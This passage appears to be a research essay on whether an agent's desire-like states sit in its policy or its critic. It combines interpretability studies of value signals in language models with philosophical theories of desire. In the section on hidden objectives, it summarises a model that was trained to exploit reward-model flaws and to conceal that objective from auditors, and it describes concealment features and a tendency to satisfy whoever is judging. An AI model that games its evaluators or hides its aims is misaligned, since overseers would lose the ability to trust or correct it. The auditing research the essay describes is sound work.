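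The method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a small probe to predict expected reward from the model's own activations, then uses the prediction as the baseline for further training. The policy's activations can thus supply information that a separate critic would otherwise have to learn, although the probe still performs a critic's function.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, provide better evidence of how a model uses an estimate of success. They wrote 300 conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. In the first paragraph written after the model had discovered the rule, they separately averaged the activations before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector they call the value axis.

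They then tested the vector on Qwen3-8B in other tasks. Its activity was higher when the model expressed confidence in a maths answer and dropped just before the model changed its approach. Adding the vector made the model correct itself less often, and subtracting it made the model backtrack more. In coding tasks, adding the vector led to shorter solutions with fewer explanatory comments.

Like V(s), this state tracks expected success and affects whether the model continues, but it doesn't seem to make one option more attractive than another. When the researchers raised the value of a word in a list of options, the model did not choose it more often. They conclude that the state reflects the model's confidence in its own progress rather than how desirable the word is.

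Training can change this confidence. The researchers trained copies of the model to pick a particular word, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a critic. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 36.2 percent of tests, up from 21 percent. When told to use their preferred word in variable names, these models also wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident.

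### Prediction errors for someone else's rewards

Some language models also compute something like the prediction error δ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. In one task, the model made two left-or-right choices in a row and received a reward only after the second. The prompt told it to maximise reward and included the results of earlier rounds. The model often learned the best choices without any change to its weights.

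Among the features that sparse autoencoders found in Llama's activations, the best match to the prediction errors of a standard learning algorithm had a correlation of 0.58. Setting this feature to zero made the model earn less reward, and lowering it further made later activations track Q-values less closely. This is fairly good evidence that Llama uses a signal related to prediction error to learn within a conversation.

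In another task, a different agent received the rewards. Llama read a record of that agent moving through a 5×5 grid and had to predict its next action. The researchers again found features that matched the agent's Q-values and prediction errors, and removing four error-related features made Llama's predictions worse. The model represented how good an action was for the agent, which did not require the model to share the agent's goal.

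The model also developed similar error signals when it predicted a sequence of places without any rewards. A prediction error can be about which place comes next, so finding one does not show that a model is evaluating anything.

### Goals on the page and goals behind the choice

When a language model processes a story about a thief who wants a diamond, representing that goal helps it predict what the thief will do. For a goal to belong to the model in a stronger sense, the state that represents it should guide the model's own choices, and should keep doing so when the text describes someone with a different goal.

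In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B moves through a grid towards a goal. Probes could decode the positions of the model and the goal, but activation patching did not reliably change the model's behaviour. The goal was part of the task, so decoding its position shows only that the model had processed this information.

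*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for goals that arise while a model works. In multi-step coding tasks, the researchers could read the next step from certain attention heads several tokens before the model began to write it. This early encoding resembles the plans in the Sokoban network. It shows that the model prepares a step in advance, but the step may only serve an aim set by the user.

Preferences are a more direct test because the model has to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, could explain the answers. If it can, the model should usually choose the outcome with the higher number, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. More capable models were more consistent in this sense. But a utility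 function can fit a model's choices without being represented inside the model.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks, then trained linear probes to predict those utilities from the activations at the end of each task description. Steering the models with the probe vectors changed which tasks they chose. Of the states found in language models, the one these probes detect comes closest to a value representation that regulates choice.

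However, the signal's sign flipped when the researchers gave the model an evil persona, so the state seems to represent the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. One could say that the goal belongs to the character, one of many the network can play, or that the network has whatever preferences it is acting on at the time. The result fits both descriptions, but it is evidence against a single fixed set of preferences that operates regardless of the persona.

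### An objective added by training

Researchers can also train an objective into a model and see whether others can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it thinks reward models rate highly, even when it knows the ratings are flawed. According to one reader's notes on the paper, they first trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, then used further training, including reinforcement learning with a reward model, to teach it to exploit 47 of them and hide its objective. The model also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

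Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three uncovered it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and questions to the model. A feature related to reward models would not be enough to identify the objective, because a model that had only read the documents would also need to represent what they describe.

Later work shows how difficult this distinction is. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) released a similar model for others to study. An informal analysis, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, found features that were more active when a model of this kind hid its behaviour than when it admitted to it. Some of these features already existed in the base model. A follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, found that features associated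 with deflecting questions appeared only after the model was trained to resist interrogation, and not after it was trained to exploit the flaws. These features therefore probably concern hiding the objective rather than pursuing it.

The follow-up also tested whether the model adapts to the preferences of reward models in particular. The prompts attributed a certain preference to a reward model, a peer reviewer or another evaluator. Across 2,250 answers, the model adapted equally to all of them. A model with the specific goal of pleasing reward models should have favoured their preferences, so this copy may have learned a more general tendency to satisfy whoever is judging it.

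### Pretraining and other learned evaluators

How much these results show about the need for a critic depends on the training each model had received. In the table, "pretraining" means learning to predict text, and "post-training" means the later stages that turn the model into an assistant.

| Work | Model | Training | Critic or reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Pretraining | None |
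| Xu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, original version | Pretraining | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Pretraining and post-training, then DPO | None in the DPO stage; earlier effects not separated |
| *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* | Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B | Pretraining and post-training | Effects not separated |
| *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* | An Anthropic model | Invented documents, then training to exploit flaws | Reward model; effect of a critic not tested |

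The results in the first two rows are the best evidence that value-related states can arise without a critic, but they are also the most vulnerable to confounding by pretraining. People wrote most of the text these models learned from, and they often describe what they want, how well a plan is going and when they change their minds. A model can pick up these patterns by predicting text. The results therefore don't show that reward alone would produce such states in a randomly initialized network.

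In the last row, a learned reward model is part of both the training and the objective. Even if the training had used GRPO instead of an algorithm with a critic, a trained network would still have evaluated the model. Removing the critic would show that the model doesn't need a network that predicts its future scores, but it wouldn't show that the model could have learned the objective without any learned evaluator.

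A cleaner experiment would train the maze mouse with GRPO from random weights. The mouse would attempt each maze four times, and the game would reward it for reaching the cheese. Training would use no critic, reward model, demonstrator or human text. If channels that track the cheese appeared and editing them redirected the mouse, a critic would not be necessary for that goal representation. If no such channels appeared, researchers would need to check that the mouse had learned to find the cheese as reliably as it does with PPO before attributing the result to the missing critic.

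## What the findings show under different theories of desire

Even if a maze mouse trained without a critic developed cheese channels, that result would not show that the channels amount to a desire, or that an agent trained with a critic has all its desires in the policy. Those claims need an argument that combines the experiments with a theory of desire:

1. A state that directs behaviour towards an outcome across varied situations is desire-like.
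2. Researchers have found such states in trained networks.
3. These states belong to the policy.
4. Removing the critic does not change the agent's behaviour.

Therefore, the policy alone houses the agent's desire-like states.

### Objections to each premise

An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn challenges Premise 1. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) uses it against the action-based theory. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. Likewise, a mouse that heads for cheese might not want the cheese.

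The words "across varied situations" help distinguish desires from mere tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a woman who can tend to stutter without wanting to. The more careful action-based theory therefore requires a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring the outcome about. The mouse finds cheese in mazes it has never seen, so its behavior is more than a tic. If Radioman also fetched batteries and climbed on chairs to reach high shelves, an action theorist could reasonably say that he wants the radios on, however strange the desire. Premise 1 also requires only that the state be desire-like.

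A critic of premise 2 can object that the cheese channels may only record where the cheese is. A defender can reply by distinguishing standing desires from occurrent ones. A person has a standing desire for cake even while asleep, and an occurrent desire when the thought of cake sends them to the kitchen. Pober compares a standing desire to a light bulb connected to a switch, because it is a way the system is organised, whether or not anything is currently active.

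In the maze network, a standing desire for cheese would consist of the weights that turn activations marking the cheese's location into moves towards it. Those activations would only trigger the desire, so editing them could trigger it in the wrong place without changing the desire itself, which is roughly what happened in the experiments. This reply preserves the premise, but it makes the desire hard to distinguish from the network's general ability to find its way to cheese.

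The shared trunk poses a problem for premise 3, since the critic may use the same states as the policy. The defender can answer that a state belongs to the policy if the policy uses it, even if other components also use it. That answer is enough for premise 3, but it doesn't support the word "alone" in the conclusion.

Premise 4 has to provide that support. It is false of agents that use their critic to search, so the defender has to restrict the argument to agents like the maze mouse. Even then, the argument needs the unlisted premise that a part of an agent holds no desires if removing it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

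Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are a counterexample to this hidden premise. These imaginary creatures can't move, but they feel hope when the sun comes out and despair when the clouds gather. If they lost the capacity to feel, they would seem to lose their desire for sunshine too, yet their behaviour wouldn't change, because they have none. A defender might call their attitudes wishes instead of desires. Tan answers that a person who learns how to bring about something they had only wished for gains a belief, while their attitude towards the thing stays the same.

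Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are imagined beings who can't act but still have desires about the weather. They undermine the deletion test, under which a critic has no desires if removing it after training leaves the policy's behavior unchanged. But they don't show that critics have desires, because the Weather Watchers feel hope and despair, and nothing suggests that a critic does.

### Pleasure and the appearance of goodness

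The experiments reveal little about desire as pleasure-based theories define it. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies proposes that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines it. A chess engine does something structurally similar when it evaluates a position it might reach, but evaluating a position is not the same as feeling pleasure in it. The experiments measure activations and moves, so they give no direct evidence of pleasure in the policy or the critic.

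According to another family of theories, to desire something is to have it appear good to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes versions by Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie in which this appearance resembles a perception and can differ from what the person believes. For example, someone may believe that a medical check-up is good without it seeming good to them, and on these theories they don't desire it.

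The critic is an obvious place to look for an appearance of goodness, since its output rises with expected reward. But a prediction of reward represents a state as good only if reward counts as good for the agent. Rats also seem to want to escape from cats, although they apparently can't represent anything as good. If rats can have desires without representing goodness, a network's desires, if it has any, may not depend on its value estimate either.

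### The reward-based theory

Schroeder developed the reward-based theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and, with Nomy Arpaly, *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Pober repeats their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. The partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile or something it stood for, such as approval.

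The learning signal lasts only a moment, but Juan wants approval even when he isn't dancing. His desire is therefore the lasting arrangement by which any representation of approval contributes to a learning signal.

Tan presents evidence that this arrangement matters more than pleasure. In one experiment, people with a history of heroin addiction could earn morphine injections by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did so for a 3.75-milligram dose, although they had rated that dose as worthless and reported no pleasure from it. They would not do it for salt water, so the morphine evidently worked as a reward without being pleasant.

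The main argument for the theory comes from neuroscience. Schroeder holds that a single dopamine-releasing system is a common cause of action, pleasure and reward-based learning. Tan compares learning signals with the chemical composition of water. People recognise water by its look and taste, but it has those properties because it is H₂O, so a liquid with a different composition would not be water even if it looked and tasted the same. Tan argues that the learning signal similarly explains why people pursue and enjoy what they want, and that it is therefore the essential part of desire.

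### Received and expected reward

According to Pober, the brain's reward system constantly computes how much reward the organism is receiving and how much it can expect next. These quantities correspond roughly to r and V(s) in an actor-critic agent's prediction error.

Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part of the system that registers received reward. They reject expected reward because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. On this view, the desire is in neither the policy nor the critic, which only predicts reward. Haas explains that an animal's brain has to work out which sensations are rewarding, whereas an artificial agent's reward comes from outside. In the maze, the game code checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese and awards the points. So on the original theory, the closest thing to a desire for cheese is the reward function, which is outside the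 agent in most diagrams.

Pober argues that desire should be tied to expected reward instead. He imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along. Homer loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. As an adult, he buys one, his mouth watering, but finds it far too sweet. The theory seems to imply that he didn't want it. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge always wanted a certain kind of taste and didn't know that frog legs had it, and that Homer wrongly believed the bar still had the taste he wanted. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire for frog legs and that Homer did want the bar.

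In Pober's revised theory, to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. The desire is a lasting disposition to produce a learning signal in response to cues for the thing. For example, once monkeys have learned that a blinking light means they can get juice, the light produces the signal and the juice no longer does, because they already expect it.

The corridor mouse from the start of the report shows how the two theories differ. The errors in the table come from the mouse's update rule. In the last two columns, the reward function and the critic count as parts of the mouse.

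| Stage | Error on entering the second square | Error on reaching the cheese | Wants cheese, original theory | Wants cheese, revised theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| After one successful episode | 0.45 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| After full training, with updates still running | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| After the updates stop | Not computed | Not computed | No | No |

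The errors in the third row are zero only because everything happens as predicted. If someone removed the cheese, the error on the third square would be 0 − 1 = −1, so the mechanism that produces learning signals is still in place.

Pober prefers expected reward mainly because a desire has to be active before its object arrives in order to move a person to get it, and received reward comes too late for that. The argument works well for a brain in which expected reward influences action, but badly for a plain PPO agent, whose critic makes its estimate at the right time but plays no part in choosing the move. By Pober's reasoning, that critic lacks the influence on action that made expected reward a good candidate for desire, although the critic in a chess engine that searches has it.

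Pober also has to answer Arpaly and Schroeder's point about truth. He argues that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny tomorrow, but call for different responses. If it rains, someone who believed it would be sunny should revise the belief, while someone who wants sun and owns a weather machine should change the weather. A value estimate could therefore be a prediction and still work as a desire in an agent that acts to bring about the states it rates highly. A training algorithm, however, treats the estimate like a belief, because it corrects the estimate whenever the rewards don't match it.

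### A policy that has stopped learning

When a developer finishes training an agent like the maze mouse, only the policy needs to keep running, and nobody computes rewards or errors any more. On either version of the reward-based theory, the deployed mouse therefore has no desires, even though it goes to the cheese exactly as it did at the end of training.

This is hard to accept when applied to a person. Suppose Anna permanently loses the ability to learn from reward. She still makes tea when she is thirsty, goes to the shop when she has run out, and takes another route when the road is closed. If the shop's new tea disappoints her, she keeps buying it, because the disappointment never changes her habits. Most people would say that Anna has a learning problem but still wants tea.

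Tan's account is compatible with this answer if Anna's brain still produces learning signals. For Tan, treating something as a reward means creating the signal, whether or not learning follows. Anna might therefore have the signal without learning from it. A developer could do something similar by continuing to compute the mouse's prediction errors without applying the updates, though it is debatable whether a number that can no longer change anything is still a learning signal.

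A reward theorist can doubt that Anna would still go to the shop if her signals stopped altogether. Tan points out that people with the most severe forms of Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-releasing cells, lose the ability to move voluntarily. Humans who lost the signal completely might therefore be unable to act. In artificial agents, developers routinely separate action from the learning signal. The deployed mouse acts towards an outcome with no learning signal at all, which Anna may be able to do only in a thought experiment.

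One could say that such a creature acts from habit. Tan's example is Phong, who leaves the refrigerator door open when he is hungry and is annoyed about it later. The mouse is more flexible, since it finds routes through new mazes, but its trips to an empty corner look like a habit.

The deployed mouse also raises a problem for the method behind the theory. As Pober describes it, Arpaly and Schroeder start with the typical role of desire, which is to motivate intentional action, then look for whatever plays that role in the brain and find the reward system. The same search in a deployed maze agent would find the policy. Tan's comparison with water suggests instead that the policy only superficially resembles a desiring creature, but the comparison assumes that learning signals explain the behaviour. In a deployed network, learning signals explain how the policy was formed but play no part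 in what it does now.

A network can sometimes learn without any change to its weights. In the study by Demircan and colleagues, Llama did so with the help of a signal that resembled a prediction error. On the reward-based theory, a system like this could have a desire-like state inside its policy during deployment. That would fit the policy-only view, though the model would qualify because its policy performed part of a critic's function. The case is still uncertain, because similar signals appeared when the model predicted another agent's moves.

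This possibility doesn't apply to the maze mouse, which has no memory, or to the Leela network without search. The Sokoban network has a memory, but researchers have mainly found plans in it and haven't shown that the network learns from reward during a level.

### Tan's case for desires in machines

Tan argues that an actor-critic system can have desires because it can represent something as a reward. The example is an agent that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top, a task called CartPole. The critic's estimates guide the choice of push, and after each push the system computes the error

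δ = r − Vᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the estimate for the push it chose. It moves Vᵢ in the direction of the error.

For example, suppose the estimates are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and the actor chooses in proportion to them, so it goes left 60 percent of the time. If it goes left and receives a reward of 1, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the critic corrects half of the error, the estimate for left rises to 0.8, and the chance of going left next time becomes 0.8/1.2, or about 67 percent.

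To show that these numbers mean something to the system, Tan uses a theory of representation by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On this theory, an internal state has content if it helps the system perform a task and meets three conditions:

- The system reaches the same outcome from many starting points. A trained agent rights the pole whichever way it tips.
- Some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has made the system good at reaching the outcome, so its success is no accident.
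- The internal state correlates with a relevant fact, and the system uses that correlation to reach the outcome.

The prediction error meets the third condition because it tracks how far the reward differed from the estimate, and the system uses it to improve. Since the system also uses r to trigger learning, Tan concludes that it plausibly has desires if the reward-based theory is true.

Tan's conclusion doesn't directly apply to the maze mouse, whose critic has no influence on its moves. Tan also describes the critic as working out the reward from the pole's new position, but the environment normally supplies the reward. The theory requires a representation of something, such as an upright pole, that contributes to a learning signal. If the agent receives only the number 1, it is unclear whether it wants an upright pole, the number, or anything at all. Even if Tan is right, the desires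 belong to a system that includes the learning algorithm, so the argument counts against the policy-only view.

Shea's theory also provides a way to work out what a policy's internal states represent, even without the reward-based theory. Tan discusses the standard example of a frog whose visual cells fire at small dark objects. This helps the frog only because the objects are usually flies, so on Shea's account the cells represent food. The same reasoning applies to the mouse. If a state pushes it towards the top-right corner, that push was rewarded in training only because the cheese was nearby. The state would then represent the cheese's likely location, and a mouse that walks to an empty corner would be mistaken about where the cheese is, rather than pursuing a second goal.

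### Criticisms of the reward-based theory

In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Leonard Katz (2005) objects that Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* merges two meanings of "reward". In everyday language, a reward is something a person deserves or works for, while in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour, even if the animal does not know why its behaviour has changed. Katz argues that Schroeder needs the two to be the same, because only the everyday sense connects rewards with getting what one wants. The objection is even stronger for reinforcement learning, where "reward" only names a number in an update rule.

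Katz also questions what Schroeder's theory implies about hunger. Schroeder holds that we want food as a means to something we want more deeply, which is stable levels of sugar, salt and other substances in the body. It seems a stretch to say that a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll wants it only as a means to those stable levels. The biological purpose of a learning system need not be what the creature wants, and Turner makes a similar point about reward and trained agents.

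Katz notes that dopamine signals in the brain also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that about 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant events. This weakens the argument that a clean reward signal is the common cause of everything people associate with desire. Prediction error in an artificial agent has an exact definition, so the criticism undermines the reasons for believing the theory more than its application to machines.

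The theory is also far from common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody learns what a desire is by hearing about reward-based learning, and that on this theory a creature could have desires even if it could neither move nor feel. Because of these oddities, the case for the theory depends mostly on the brain evidence, though they don't refute it, since science often revises ordinary ideas.

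### Attributing desires from behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has a desire if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a good way to predict what it will do. Daniel Dennett, the best known of them, used a chess-playing computer as an early example. They attribute the desire to the whole system, so on their view it makes little sense to ask whether it is in the policy or the critic.

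For an interpretationist, an internal state matters only if it helps to predict behaviour. The assumption that the chess engine Leela wants to win predicts its moves better with search on than with it off. An interpretationist could therefore attribute different desires to the full engine and to the network alone, although both contain the same trained weights.

Predicting an agent's behaviour doesn't always identify a single desire, because the same behaviour can be optimal for many different rewards. An interpretationist can prefer the simplest attribution or test the agent in more situations. Placing the cheese far from the corner, for example, separated two descriptions of the mouse that had made the same predictions throughout training.

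### Learned evaluation and learned circuits

Writers on AI alignment also disagree about where an agent's values are located. Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, suggests that human preferences may largely be the estimates of a critic. On this hypothesis, the critic in a person who values freedom responds to the concept of freedom much as a mouse's critic responds to a light that signals food. Herd hopes that the developers of an AI with such a critic would have a fairly simple place to read and edit its values.

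Byrnes reaches a similar position in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The essay describes an agent that learns a model of the world, learns to predict reward, and chooses plans it predicts will lead to high reward. Byrnes identifies the agent's desires with these learned predictions. He compares the learning algorithm to a little demon that can see the reward and edits the agent's desires to match it. If the agent gives a plan 10 points of desire and the plan brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire.

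Turner, by contrast, looks for values in the computations that reward has strengthened inside the policy. Turner is writing only about agents that act without consulting a critic, while Byrnes discusses agents designed to plan with learned value estimates, so their views are less opposed than they sound. Byrnes says that in agents without this design, planning may or may not develop, and any goal it serves may differ from the reward.

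Byrnes defines a desire as anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both options are available and under consideration. He means actual parts of the agent's cognition, so he would not accept attributing a desire to an agent only because doing so helps predict its behaviour. Under this definition, the maze mouse's desires are in its policy, because nothing else in the agent influences its choice.

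Byrnes and Turner also agree that an agent need not want reward. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a reward signal in the brain. Once the prediction is accurate, the prediction error disappears and the learning process stops making changes. If the child later learns about the brain signal itself, no error remains to make that signal desirable, so the child keeps wanting candy.

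On Schroeder's reward-based theory, desire depends on the arrangement that produces learning signals, which corresponds more closely to the demon and the reward than to the desires the demon edits. If the demon vanished, the agent would keep its desires as Byrnes describes them and could still act on them, but on Schroeder's theory it would lose its desires.

Alignment writers disagree partly about the brain. A reader objected to Herd that many people have no wish to take heroin, even though they know it would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system. The reader concluded that the actor stores this preference, having learned it over a lifetime. Herd replied that the critic also evaluates the consequences people imagine, such as withdrawal, but conceded that it may play no part in habits until after the action. They agreed on most of the mechanism and differed mainly about how much of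 human behaviour the critic guides directly. The original reward-based theory implies, more surprisingly, that people whose brains would treat heroin as a reward already want it, much as Marge already wanted frog legs.

Reversing the sign of every value estimate in Leela could show how much depends on architecture. In the earlier example of its search formula, one move scored 0.50 and another 0.25, so the search tried the first. With the signs reversed, the scores would be about −0.10 and 0.05, and the search would try the second. Over many positions, the engine would tend to steer towards positions that the original estimates rated as losing, except where the policy head's probabilities or a checkmate found by the rules outweighed the reversed estimates. With search switched off, the same edit would not change any moves.
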